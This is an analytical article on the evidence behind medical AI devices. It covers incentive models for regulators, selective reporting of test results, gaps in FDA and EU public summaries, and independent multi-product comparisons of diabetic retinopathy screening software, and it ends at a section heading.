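When the regulator pays a single reward R for a score of at least a, the scheme deters worthless products if R/a is no more than the entry cost C. For a $40 million reward, the score must reach at least 8 if entry costs $5 million, and at least 80 if it costs $0.5 million. The company may test for as long as it likes, but the score must include all the data. If the company leaves out a month of poor results, deterrence is no longer guaranteed.

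Companies are also often unsure how good their own products are. In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), the regulator offers several tests at different prices, and a company's choice among them reveals something about its confidence in its product. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) extends this kind of scheme to cases where the results also depend on quantities that don't matter to the regulator and the company may not know. Regulators of medical AI offer nothing quite like these menus of tests, but a company that volunteers for a large prospective trial when a test on archived data would be enough is presumably showing some confidence in its product.

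### Selection that the regulator expects

The models so far assume that the company reports everything it finds. The full version of *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio et al., 2018) instead models a researcher who collects k results and reports only the n highest. The evaluator knows k and how the results were selected, and adjusts for the selection. The paper examines whether the evaluator learns more or less from those n results than from n chosen at random.

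An evaluator can sometimes learn more from a company's best result than from a single random test. Suppose the invented company runs five equally precise tests and reports the highest AUC. If the results follow a bell curve, a regulator who knows there were five tests can subtract the average excess of 1.16 standard errors. The corrected result has a standard deviation of 0.67 standard errors, compared with 1 for a single random test, because the highest values from repeated sets of five draws tend to be close together.

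With some other kinds of random variation, selection makes the evidence worse. An exponential distribution has a long upper tail, so the highest of five results varies more than a single result, with a standard deviation 1.21 times as large. The Gumbel distribution lies between these cases. Selection only shifts its results upwards by a known amount, so the evaluator loses nothing.

The general condition concerns the reverse hazard rate, f(x|θ)/F(x|θ). Here θ is the true quality, f is the density of results at x, and F is the probability of a result below x. Compare this rate for a better product, θ′, with the rate for a worse one, θ:

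[f(x|θ′)/F(x|θ′)] / [f(x|θ)/F(x|θ)].

If this ratio rises with x for every such pair, expected selection makes the evidence more informative. If it falls with x and results have no upper limit (a technical requirement), selection makes the evidence less informative. Mathematicians call this condition on the ratio log-supermodularity in the first case and log-submodularity in the second. The version that Di Tillio and colleagues (2021) published in *Econometrica* keeps it.

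This result compares one selected test with one random test. A regulator who saw all five could do better by averaging them, which would reduce the standard deviation to 0.45 standard errors. Di Tillio and colleagues point out that a researcher who is allowed to select has more reason to collect extra data, so an evaluator might sometimes prefer to allow selection. With Gumbel variation, though, the researcher gains nothing from the extra data and would be better off if they could promise not to collect them.

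The regulator must also know k. Uncertainty about k tends to hurt the evaluator, although selection can help even an unsuspecting evaluator who is strongly inclined to reject, because it gets more good products accepted and may let through relatively few bad ones. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, a laboratory experiment on a model of this kind, people playing the researcher selected much as the theory predicts, while those playing the evaluator often departed from it. The researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample, and the evaluators lost when they leaned against approval, as a cautious regulator might.

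Selecting individual X-rays is worse than selecting whole tests. For sensitivity, each X-ray counts only as a hit or a miss, which violates the assumptions behind the favourable result. Suppose the company has 200 X-rays of collapsed lungs and may report results for any 100 of them. Software that catches 90% gives the company 180 hits to choose from, and software that catches 60% gives it 120. The company can therefore report 100 hits out of 100 for either product. Even a regulator who knew exactly how the company chose the X-rays could not use these results to tell the two products apart.

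### From drug trials to device tests

Bates and colleagues assume in their model that the agent takes no hidden action that affects the outcome. A drug company can't easily break this assumption by running a large trial twice in secret, because each trial takes years and involves hundreds of patients and doctors. But a software company can run its model on another hospital's archive in an afternoon. It can therefore know a good deal about the result before it proposes a test, so it would be wrong to say the company has a 2.5% chance of passing.

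The models also give each product a single true quality. The quality of medical AI depends on the hospital, so the company may sincerely believe in a product that works well on its own archive. Sitek and colleagues also mention that developers can train the same model several times from slightly different starting points and get versions that score alike on the test set but differ in real use. The company then doesn't know which version is good, and an incentive scheme can't get it to reveal information it doesn't have.

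*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to AI, and its experiment shows how much the outcome depends on who picks the cases. The experiment compared two models that classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds. One relied on the background, because 95% of the waterbirds in its training photographs appeared over water, while the other relied on it less. The regulator charged an entry fee of 15 units and paid up to 250 depending on the evidence. The model that relied less on the background earned the maximum payment, while the other could not earn back its fee.

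Almost all the difference in what the two models earned came from hard photographs, such as waterbirds on land. Singh and colleagues assume the test photographs are a random sample from a fixed population, but a company that chose its own could leave out the waterbirds on land. The models' earnings under the scheme would then differ little.

Singh and colleagues also find that a company can sometimes pass a rule that sets a minimum score for every subgroup by mixing models that each fail it. Suppose one model catches 95% of collapsed lungs on portable X-rays and 70% on the rest, while another does the reverse. Both fail a rule that requires 80% in each group. A company that picks one of the two at random for each X-ray will catch 82.5% in both groups and pass, without having improved either model. Singh and colleagues prove that when mixing failing models can produce a passing one, no payment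 scheme can deter every non-compliant company and attract every compliant one.

Authorisation also involves more than a single pass mark, since an FDA reviewer can ask for more data and a company that fails can fix its software and reapply. Even a company with a decent product can benefit from selecting easier cases. If those cases would raise its chance of passing from 60% to 90%, they are worth 30% of $40 million, or $12 million. The models are most informative about companies that should not seek authorisation, but the more common temptation is probably to make an adequate product look good.

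### What restrains manufacturers

Bates and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out lawsuits, insurers that may refuse to pay much for a poorly supported product, and damage to a company's reputation. Suppose that, once the product is on the market, there is a chance q that someone discovers how poor it is, and that discovery costs the company L. A company with a worthless product then applies only if

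p × (R − q × L) > C.

With the $0.5 million test, the company stays away once q × L, the chance of discovery times the loss, exceeds $20 million. The loss must therefore exceed $40 million if the chance of discovery is 50%, or $200 million if it is 10%. L could include damages, lost sales and the cost of a recall.

Companies that dislike risk will be more cautious about applying for approval than companies that are indifferent to it. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) calculates the largest share of approved drugs that could be ineffective, given that companies choose whether to apply. For a drug that could earn $25 billion if effective, and a rule that lets through 0.5% of ineffective drugs, the limit is 39% if companies are indifferent to risk and 23% if they strongly dislike it. Under a rule that lets through 5%, the limits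 are 89% and 78%. These are worst cases, not estimates, but they suggest that companies' caution can't make up for a loose standard.

How well these incentives work depends mostly on how likely a failure is to be discovered, which for medical AI varies with the kind of failure. Sitek and colleagues write that a spectacular error can badly damage trust in a product, even one that otherwise meets its specification. They cite research showing that people lose confidence in algorithms faster than in human forecasters after watching them make mistakes. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to prevent such errors.

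A sensitivity of 77% in a product advertised at 90% is much harder to notice. Triage software leaves every X-ray in the queue, so a radiologist will eventually open the ones it missed. The patient may have waited longer, but the hospital may never connect the delay with the software, and the patient would struggle to prove in court that the delay caused harm. To find the true sensitivity, someone has to collect the hospital's X-rays of collapsed lungs and count how many the software flagged. Hospitals don't always have the staff for that, and a manufacturer can decline to take part in an independent comparison. Liability, recalls and reputation probably deter companies from selling software that doesn't work, but they seem to do much less to deter them from using a test set that is somewhat too easy. They have even less effect on a company that doesn't know its test set is easy, and may discourage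 it from checking.

A hold on a 510(k) submission delays sales, so a company with a good product has a financial reason to design a test that the reviewer will accept the first time. The FDA can help through voluntary planning meetings, where it can ask for community hospitals or more cases of slight lung collapse before the company pays for the test. A company that later departs from the agreed protocol will have to explain why, which makes it harder to drop a hospital where the software did poorly. But the company may already have run its software on six hospitals' archives before the meeting, and it can propose the three where the software did best.

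## What submissions contain and what the public can see

Before the FDA clears a medical AI product, its reviewers read a submission that few outsiders see, while the public gets a short summary. Much of the criticism of the evidence behind these products comes from researchers who counted what the summaries contain, so it is about what manufacturers disclose publicly. A manufacturer may have tested its product more thoroughly than its summary suggests, and may have told the FDA more than the public.

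### What goes into a US submission

In *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023), FDA scientists Petrick, Chen and colleagues single out four parts of a submission: a description of the model, the data, tests of the software alone and, for many products, a reader study.

Reviewers want an engineering description of the model that covers its inputs, the processing before and after it runs, the layers of the network, and how the developers trained it and chose its cutoffs. They use this to work out how the company should have tested the product and whether it is likely to work on other machines and patients. Suppose a company's software shrinks every X-ray to a small square before scoring it. A reviewer can then ask whether a thin rim of air is still visible after the shrinking, and can request separate results for X-rays with thin rims.

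To describe the data, Petrick and colleagues recommend tables of patients' characteristics, the reason for each examination, the type and size of the disease, and the make and settings of the machine. They also suggest a flow chart of the whole development process, because developers often try several models before settling on one. A reviewer could see from such a chart that the tuning X-rays and the test X-rays came from the same hospital. For software that marks suspicious spots, FDA guidance also covers the electronic data and the scoring method, which determines how close a mark must be to a real finding to count as a hit.

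In a reader study, the statistical analysis has to allow for differences between readers as well as between cases. Otherwise the result applies only to the radiologists who took part. Petrick and colleagues acknowledge that reader studies are often retrospective "laboratory" studies, in which the readers see the images but not the patient's history, and disease is more common than in clinical practice. Such a study can isolate the effect of the software, but it doesn't measure how well the radiologists would do in their everyday work. Some makers of colonoscopy software have instead submitted prospective studies with two groups of patients.

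All this describes what the FDA would like to receive. No outsider has counted how many submissions contain it, but there are signs that many fall short at first. Petrick and colleagues write that the agency is "particularly concerned" about whether companies' studies, which often cover a narrow range of patients and sites, apply to practice across the country. Review times also suggest shortfalls. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that AI devices cleared through the 510(k) process in 2024 took a median of 151 days from submission to clearance. The FDA's target is 90 days, excluding the time a company spends answering the agency's questions, so the typical applicant probably had some to answer.

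### What the FDA publishes

The public documents differ by regulatory route. *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* (Lui and Wang, 2026) lists 510(k) summaries, De Novo decision summaries, and summaries of safety and effectiveness for premarket approvals. The company writes the 510(k) summary, and federal regulations require only a brief discussion of its tests.

The FDA rarely publishes documents explaining its own reasoning. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found an FDA decision summary for only 46 of 903 AI devices. For the other 95%, outsiders depend mainly on what the company chose to disclose. Petrick and colleagues concede that the public summaries "may lack some types of information needed by specific stakeholders".

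A company may also have a commercial reason to be brief, because rivals can copy the design of its test from the summary.

### The search for registered trials

In the newest audit of US devices, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for clinical trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They used a program to collect links to ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages, then checked the trials by hand and searched for publications.

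Of the 1,357 devices, 34 (2.5%) were linked to a registered trial. Twelve devices had posted results, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three had a trial whose main endpoint was an outcome that directly affects patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to manage daily life. Another three trials measured processes such as workflow, and the remaining 28 measured accuracy or another indirect endpoint. The paper's abstract describes all 34 trials as prospective, but its breakdown lists four as retrospective, which leaves 30 prospective trials.

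A device outside the 34 may still have been tested well. The search would miss a registered trial if the FDA's page had no link to it, and it did not systematically cover unregistered studies. Companies have little reason to register a test on archived images, so a product such as Qure.ai's can have a published sensitivity, a confidence interval and three expert readers and still count as a device without a trial. This probably explains much of the gap between specialties. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials for 3 of 1,059 radiology devices but for 12 of 126 cardiovascular ones, and radiology software is much easier to test on archived data than a heart monitor is.

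The figure of three devices is also hard to interpret because Abulibdeh and colleagues had no comparison group of devices without AI. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the gap is specific to AI. They also write that a lack of published evidence does not necessarily mean that the regulator did its job badly.

The audit shows that outsiders can seldom check a manufacturer's plan. A company that registers a trial before it has results puts its endpoint and its rules for enrolling patients on public record, which makes favourable selection harder. The audit found no public protocol for the 1,323 devices without a linked trial, though the FDA's files may contain dated ones. Most of the registered trials were small. At most nine enrolled over 500 people, and only nine reported any results by subgroup.

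### What the summaries leave out

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, looked for clinical performance studies in the FDA's public documents for the 903 AI devices on its list at the end of August 2024. The documents reported a study for 505 devices (56%), stated that the company had done none for 218 (24%), and did not mention the matter for 180 (20%).

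Only the 180 are strictly missing entries, and we can't tell from them whether those companies ran a study. The 218 may be less troubling than they look because of the FDA's vocabulary. Petrick and colleagues class a test of the software alone as *nonclinical* testing, because nobody observes or treats a patient during it. A company could therefore truthfully write that it did no clinical study and, in the same summary, report its software's sensitivity on 600 patients' X-rays. It is unclear how many of the 218 did this. Windecker and colleagues add that some products, such as software that only generates work lists, may not need a clinical study.

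The documents often gave little detail about the 505 reported studies. They did not state the design of 259. Of the rest, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective without randomisation and 12 were randomised. Windecker and colleagues found a sensitivity for 183 of the 505 devices, a specificity for 176 and an AUC for 82. They found results or data by sex for 145 devices and by age for 117. They searched only the FDA's website, so they could have missed details that a company published in a journal.

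A separate audit in 2025 examined how companies reported benefits and risks in the summaries for 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. Of these summaries, 323 gave a sample size, with a median of 300, and 127 gave the number of sites, with a median of four. Only 195 reported a safety assessment, and 42 named possible risks to health. Companies that named no risks in the summary may still have analysed them in the submission file. The audit found three devices with patient outcomes, the same number as Abulibdeh and colleagues, but it counted outcomes mentioned in summaries, whereas they counted the main endpoints of registered trials.

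In that audit, about 19% of the devices cleared in or after 2021 had some assessment of bias between groups of patients, compared with 2.5% of earlier ones, but the share with reported safety assessments fell from 37% to 13%. Another team scored 1,012 FDA summaries on 17 aspects of transparency and found an average score of 3.3. The average rose by less than one point after regulators published their machine-learning principles in 2021.

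More recent summaries are still patchy. Almarie and colleagues reviewed all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 and found that the summaries for 49 (29%) reported both sensitivity and specificity. Some of the other 119 devices presumably had neither to report, because software that sharpens a scan or outlines an organ doesn't sort patients into sick and healthy. An audit that uses all devices as its denominator will therefore overstate the gap. Race or ethnicity appeared in 26 summaries and sex in 73. The paper's abstract says 15.5% had "demographic data", but that figure covers only race or ethnicity. Counting sex as well, the share was 46%.

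### The earlier audits and a misreported figure

In 2021, the Stanford team that trained the three collapsed-lung detectors published the best-known early audit alongside that experiment. It covered 130 devices authorised from 2015 to 2020. For 126 of them, the public summaries described only retrospective studies. The team found no publicly reported evaluation at more than one site for 93 of the 130.

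Only 41 of the 130 summaries gave the number of test sites, and four of those reported a single site. The other 89 omitted the number, so the share of devices tested at one site could be anywhere from 3% (4 of 130) to 72% (93 of 130, if all 89 were also tested at one site).

In 2024 a team led from the University of North Carolina reviewed 521 authorised devices in *Nature Medicine* and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them, or 43%. The review covered published testing, not training, so some news reports were wrong to say it had found that almost half of authorised AI devices were not trained on real patient data. A device among the 226 could have been trained on real X-rays, and its maker could have tested it on others and sent the results only to the FDA. The mistake may have come from the small minority of devices that the team found had been validated with artificial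 "phantom" images, but those images were also used for testing.

The audits also disagree about a seemingly simple question, which is how many devices have prospective evidence.

| Audit | Devices | With prospective evidence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2021 | 130 | 4 | 3% |
| North Carolina, 2024 | 521 | 148 | 28% |
| Benefit and risk reporting, 2025 | 691 | 53 | 8% |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 | 53 | 6% |
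| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | 30 | 2% |

The devices in these audits largely overlap, so the evidence can't have changed this much. The teams used different sources and different definitions of "prospective". Anyone who quotes one of these percentages should say which sources the team used.

### Pathology and eye products in Europe

European manufacturers disclose even less through official channels. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* points out that the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implantable and class III devices. Most medical AI falls into neither category, so researchers who want to know how a company tested a European product usually have to search journals and the company's website.

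*Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* (Matthews, McGenity and colleagues, 2024) reviews the public evidence on 26 products that analyse images of tissue slides and were on sale in the European Economic Area or Great Britain. Eleven had a peer-reviewed external validation study, and ten had a peer-reviewed internal one. Fifteen products had at least one publication, counting preprints, and seven of these went on sale before their first publication appeared. Only four of the 23 publications were independent of the manufacturer.

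Twenty-four of the 26 products came to market under older rules that put them in the lowest risk class and let manufacturers certify their own products. No outside assessor had to review their files, so for them the gap between the regulator's file and the public record is a secondary problem. The newer EU law on laboratory tests puts similar software in a higher class and requires an independent review, but transitional rules let many older products stay on sale.

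Software for eye disease has a somewhat better public record. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) found 36 products authorised in the EU, Australia or the US, 35 of them in the EU. Seven had no peer-reviewed evidence of their performance and eight had a single validation study. The rest had more, up to 22 studies for one product. But only 27% of the 131 studies reported which version of the model they had tested, so a hospital often can't tell whether a paper is about the version it is being offered. In eleven of the studies, the software affected patients' care.

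Ten of the 35 EU products were in class I, for which a notified body generally does not assess the software. For the others, a notified body should have seen clinical evidence, but Ong and colleagues could find details of the pivotal trials only on the FDA's website, and only three of the 36 products had US authorisation. So the FDA's summaries, despite their gaps, are the most informative official documents in this comparison. Readers can also infer less from a missing paper in Europe than from a blank in a US summary, because a missing paper shows only that the researchers found no publication. The company's technical file might contain a large study or a poor one.

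The public can find out even less about training data than about test data. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) scored the public documentation of 14 medical AI products. The documentation stated where the training data came from for five products and when they were collected for three. A hospital would need both facts to judge whether a test could have missed a shortcut.

### A new device and its predicate on different cases

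The summaries are particularly weak evidence for comparing products, and 510(k) clearance is based on a comparison. When companies measure their products on different X-rays, as Qure.ai and Lunit evidently did, the worse product can easily have the better figure.

Suppose the invented company names an older triage product as its predicate. The older product catches 95% of large collapsed lungs and 50% of thin rims of air. The new one catches 90% and 40%, so it is worse at both. The maker of the older product tested it on 100 large collapses and 100 thin rims. The invented company searched old reports for its cases and ended up with 180 large collapses and 20 thin rims.

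| | Older test: 100 large, 100 thin | New test: 180 large, 20 thin |
|---|---|---|
| Older product | 145 of 200 (72.5%) | 181 of 200 (90.5%) |
| New product | 130 of 200 (65%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |

The older product would perform better than the new one on either set of X-rays. But each company tested only its own product on its own set, so the published figures are 72.5% for the older product and 85% for the new one. The confidence intervals, about 66% to 79% and 80% to 90%, don't overlap, so the new product looks clearly better.

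If both summaries reported sensitivity by size of collapse, readers could see the reversal. The new product's 40% sensitivity for thin rims would still be imprecise, because it comes from 8 of 20 cases and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 61%. An easy test set raises the overall score and leaves too few hard cases to measure the product's weakness on them precisely.

The FDA advises applicants to run their product and the predicate on the same X-rays, but an applicant may be unable to do this because the predicate often belongs to a competitor with no reason to lend its software or images. The FDA holds both files, so a reviewer could in principle compare the two case mixes, but the public can't see whether the reviewer did.

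Small losses could also build up. Almarie and colleagues found that the predicates of devices cleared in 2024 had been on the market for a median of only 2.2 years. If each new product were three percentage points less sensitive than its predicate, and a slightly easier test hid the difference each time, sensitivity would fall by 15 points over five generations, or about 11 years. None of the audits shows that this has happened, but they couldn't have detected it because they checked only whether summaries contained figures, not whether the figures were comparable.

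Sometimes the predicate has no comparable figure. Almarie and colleagues identified 141 different predicates, 50 of which were not on the FDA's list of AI devices. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, a 2026 review of products for intensive care, names three whose predicates were for different conditions, parts of the body or types of image. The sensitivity of software that looks for one disease can't serve as a standard for software that looks for another. In those cases the reviewer has to rely on the special controls, the company's proposed pass mark and the quality of its test.

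A hospital choosing between two cleared products should therefore not take clearance as evidence of which is better, or even that the two would agree. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a 2026 review of AI that characterises plaque in the heart's arteries, likewise states that clearance certifies equivalence to a predicate device but does not certify that current products give comparable results or benefit patients.

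### What only the files could show

The audits show that, for a large share of authorised devices, an outsider can't tell from the official record whether the test cases resembled the intended-use population. This finding is solid because the researchers read that record directly. The audits also show that public evidence from prospective studies is uncommon and that public evidence on patient outcomes is very rare. They don't establish that the tests in the submissions were invalid, or how often manufacturers chose cases that made their products look better than they were.

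When a summary doesn't give the number of test sites, that is weak evidence at best that the company used few. A company that tested at ten hospitals would presumably want customers to know, so those that give no number may tend to have used fewer. This is probably true to some extent, and it would mean that the median of four sites, which comes from the 18% of summaries that gave a number, is too high for devices in general. But a 510(k) summary is more a regulatory form than an advertisement, and a company can give customers its better figures elsewhere.

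Access to the files would settle many of these questions. A researcher could count the hospitals, compare the severity of the cases with that in ordinary practice, and see whether any test site had also supplied training data. The files should also show which cases the company excluded, when it fixed its protocol, and what the reviewers objected to. A random sample of the 1,357 files would be enough. If 15 of 50 sampled submissions relied on a single hospital, the true share would probably lie between 17% and 43%, a much narrower range than the Stanford audit's 3% to 72%.

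The files would probably still not include trial runs that the company made on other hospitals' archives and left out of its submission. The records of those runs are on the company's own computers, and the FDA's reviewer may know no more about them than the public does.

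## How products perform on data their makers did not choose

Outsiders can run a finished product on patients the company did not select, though they can't see the test runs the company left out of its submission. Few researchers run such tests. Ong and colleagues found that only 10 of 131 published studies of authorised eye products compared two or more products on the same cases. Manufacturers had funded or co-authored 62% of the studies.

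Some of the largest comparisons are in screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Clinics photograph the retina, and trained graders decide who needs to see a specialist. Software could sort the photographs first, so that graders review only the suspicious ones.

### Eight products in the English screening programme

Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, ran eight products on photographs from a screening programme in north-east London. They used all 202,886 screening visits with images in 2021 and 2022, so nobody selected the patients. No company had developed its software on the programme's images. The reference standard was the final verdict of up to three human graders.

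*Methodology for independent evaluation of algorithms for automated analysis of medical images* (Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers also avoided mistaking a technical fault for poor accuracy. Each company first received photographs from 1,000 older visits, without the graders' verdicts, to check that its software could read them. The researchers then installed the software on a secure hospital server and confirmed that it gave the same outputs there as on the company's own computers.

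The table shows the results for referable disease, meaning disease serious enough for a hospital appointment, and for proliferative retinopathy, the most severe stage. It leaves out patients whose photographs the graders found unreadable.

| Product | Sensitivity, referable disease | Specificity | Sensitivity, proliferative disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 30.5% | 99.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 60.2% | 99.4% |
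| Eyecheckup | 95.8% | 39.9% | 97.5% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 74.5% | 95.8% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 56.0% | 98.7% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 80.9% | 97.1% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 86.5% | 96.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 75.4% | 97.7% |

All eight products caught at least 95.8% of the proliferative cases, but they differed much more in how many healthy people they flagged. The English programme expects its human graders to exceed 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity for referable disease, and only Remidio's product was above both figures. This comparison makes the products' specificity look worse, because the study counted any sign of retinopathy as a flag, including mild disease that needs no referral. But if NEC's software screened the images first, graders would still have to look at almost three quarters of all visits.

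Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the products matched or beat the human graders who look at the photographs first, at least for the more serious disease, but this depends on how one scores the humans. The first graders marked 95.8% of proliferative cases for referral but saw some retinopathy in 98.4%, and the software only had to detect some retinopathy. When the graders are scored on that same task, three of the eight products beat them. This comparison somewhat favours the graders, though, because a second grader rechecked only a tenth of the visits that they had called normal.

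The English results don't include the manufacturers' own figures, but earlier results exist for EyeArt. *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System* (Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2019) reported 91.3% sensitivity and 91.1% specificity for version 2.0 on more than 100,000 consecutive visits. The review *Artificial intelligence-driven transformations in diabetes care* describes a trial with 893 participants that found 95% sensitivity and 87% specificity for more than mild disease. In London, version 3.0.0 had a higher sensitivity than in either of these studies, but its specificity was about 27 to 31 points lower.

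Counting mild disease as a false alarm explains only part of that drop, because the software also flagged 26% of Londoners who had no retinopathy. A lower cutoff would raise sensitivity and reduce specificity in this way, and a new version of the model might too. It would be wrong to say simply that EyeArt did worse than advertised.

### Anonymous results from the United States and Finland

An earlier American study, *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021), was less reassuring. It tested seven algorithms from five companies on 311,604 images from 23,724 veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. Every algorithm was already in clinical use somewhere or had regulatory approval. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84%, measured against the original graders' verdicts.

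The veterans' health service refers patients with even mild retinopathy, whereas many health systems refer only from the moderate stage. Software designed for those systems will miss many of the mild cases. But the companies knew the threshold in advance, and three of the algorithms also did significantly worse than the human graders on moderate or worse disease.

Lee and colleagues had three specialists regrade 735 visits as a stricter check. On these, the veterans' own graders caught every readable case of proliferative disease, while one algorithm caught 74.4%. The published percentages and significance test are consistent with the algorithm missing 11 of 43 cases, so its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 61% to 87%. Even 87% would be poor for the stage of disease most likely to cause blindness.

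Readers can't tell which product this was, because Lee and colleagues had agreed to hide the names. Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025), in *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, write that the vendors asked for this and that the results were worse than those from the vendors' in-house evaluations. A hospital therefore knows that some products fell short of their makers' figures but can't work out the gap for the one it owns. (Several of the commentary's authors also worked on the English study, which named every product.)

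Results varied even more in Finland. In *Comparison of 21 artificial intelligence algorithms in automated diabetic retinopathy screening*, Kubin, Huhtinen and colleagues (2024) tested the algorithms on handheld-camera photographs of 156 patients. Sensitivity ranged from 13% to 97% and specificity from 20% to 100%. Only eight of the algorithms had a CE marking, so the worst results may have come from software that no hospital could buy. The research team also had a link to Optomed, which makes the camera and is on the English team's list of software suppliers.

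Kubin and colleagues report that the five best algorithms averaged 84% sensitivity and 91% specificity. They chose those five by their results on the same 156 patients, so some of the algorithms' lead over the others is probably due to chance.

### The same products in Tanzania

A comparison in Tanzania also included three of the products from the English study. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) reports results for 689 people in a regional screening programme in Kilimanjaro. Graders from the English programme supplied the reference standard. The Tanzanian figures include unreadable photographs, so the table uses the English sensitivities that also include them.

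| Product | London: sensitivity | London: specificity | Tanzania: sensitivity | Tanzania: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OphtAI | 83.5% | 74.5% | 83.9% | 79.0% |
| Remidio | 80.3% | 80.9% | 93.7% | 70.3% |
| MONA | 75.2% | 86.5% | 89.5% | 76.8% |

OphtAI had the highest sensitivity of the three products in London and the lowest in Tanzania. A health service that relied only on the London study would have ranked the products differently from one that relied only on the Tanzanian study, even though outsiders ran both studies and no company chose the cases.

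Differences between the patients may explain some of this. A quarter of the Tanzanians with referable disease had the proliferative stage, compared with 8% of the Londoners, and severe disease is easier to detect. That could explain why Remidio and MONA had higher sensitivity in Tanzania, but not why their specificity fell or why OphtAI's results hardly changed. The product versions or cutoffs may also have differed between the two places. A fourth product, SELENA+, had a sensitivity of 91.8% and a specificity of 72.9% in Tanzania.

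### Unreadable photographs and chest X-rays

A product can also fall short in practice by giving no answer. In its own trial, IDx-DR rejected the photographs of about 4% of participants. *Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data* describes the use of IDx-DR on 1,716 patients. The software could not analyse the photographs of 438 (28%) of the 1,583 patients who had all the photographs it required.

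A competing product, RetCAD, gave a score for all 1,618 patients who had any photographs, though it recommended excluding at least one eye for poor quality in 120 of them. A hospital that compared only the two products' sensitivities would miss the difference in how often they give a score, which affects how many patients need a second appointment. But a score for a poor photograph may be wrong, so RetCAD's higher rate of scoring doesn't make it more accurate.

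*Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence algorithm* compared one algorithm with a radiologist on chest X-rays in primary care. The algorithm's sensitivity was 48% and its specificity 98%. Its accuracy was still 95% because most possible findings were absent from most X-rays, and the algorithm correctly left them unmarked.

The confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 30% to 66%, a range consistent with only about 30 positive findings. The researchers also wanted to identify conditions the algorithm had not been trained to detect. The low sensitivity is therefore a reason for caution about using the software to rule out disease, but weak evidence that its maker had tested it on easy cases.

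### The companies that stayed away

In each of the four eye comparisons, some companies declined, did not reply or did not finish.

| Comparison | Approached or identified | Took part | Results by product name |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2021 | 23 companies | 5 companies (22%) | No |
| Finland, 2024 | 24 providers | 21 providers (88%) | No |
| England, 2025 | 25 companies | 8 companies (32%) | Yes |
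| Tanzania, 2026 | 26 systems | 4 systems (15%) | Yes |

The Tanzanian figure may overstate the number of refusals, because some of the 26 systems might not have met the study's criteria. In England, though, 17 of the 25 invited companies did not take part in a test whose results could affect purchases for a national screening programme.

Letting companies choose whether to take part probably makes products on the market look better than they are. A company can test its software on photographs from a few hospitals before it replies to an invitation, and it has little reason to accept if the results are bad. Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge that some companies may have declined for fear of poor results, and that the eight that accepted may have developed their software on populations like London's.

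Results from the missing companies could change the average considerably. The eight products in the English study had an average sensitivity of 90.6% for referable disease. If the other 17 had averaged 80%, the average for all 25 would be 83.4%, below the 85% that the programme expects of human graders. Because the real figure is unknown, the study is weak evidence about the market as a whole, although it is good evidence about the eight products it tested.

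Anonymity might attract weaker products, and the Finnish study had the highest participation and the lowest scores. But the American study also promised anonymity, and only five companies took part. The work involved may deter companies as much as the publicity does. In England, companies had to package their software to run without an internet connection, and it took between 96 and 460 days to get from invitation to verified installation. A small company with a good product might reasonably decide it couldn't spare the engineers.

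A maker's refusal to take part in these studies is therefore poor evidence against its product. The maker of IDx-DR was invited to both the English and the American studies and joined neither, although its own prospective trial is among the more demanding in the field. Google was also invited to both but does not appear in the results of either.

### Mammography in Sweden

The strongest favourable result comes from a Swedish breast screening trial (Gommers and colleagues, 2026, *The Lancet*), which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists without it. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not cause more false alarms.

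Random assignment makes this comparison much harder to distort through the choice of cases, because the two groups should contain similar proportions of small, large and hard-to-see cancers. An easy mix of patients would help both groups. Cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds also counted as missed, including ones that neither a radiologist nor the software had noticed, so the reference standard didn't depend only on what somebody saw in the images.

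Such cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore shows better detection at screening, but not whether women end up healthier. It tested radiologists working with the software in an organised national programme, so a hospital that used the same software without experienced breast radiologists could not assume it would get the same result. A good result for one mammography system is also little evidence of the accuracy of a collapsed-lung product.

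### Recalls and missing validation

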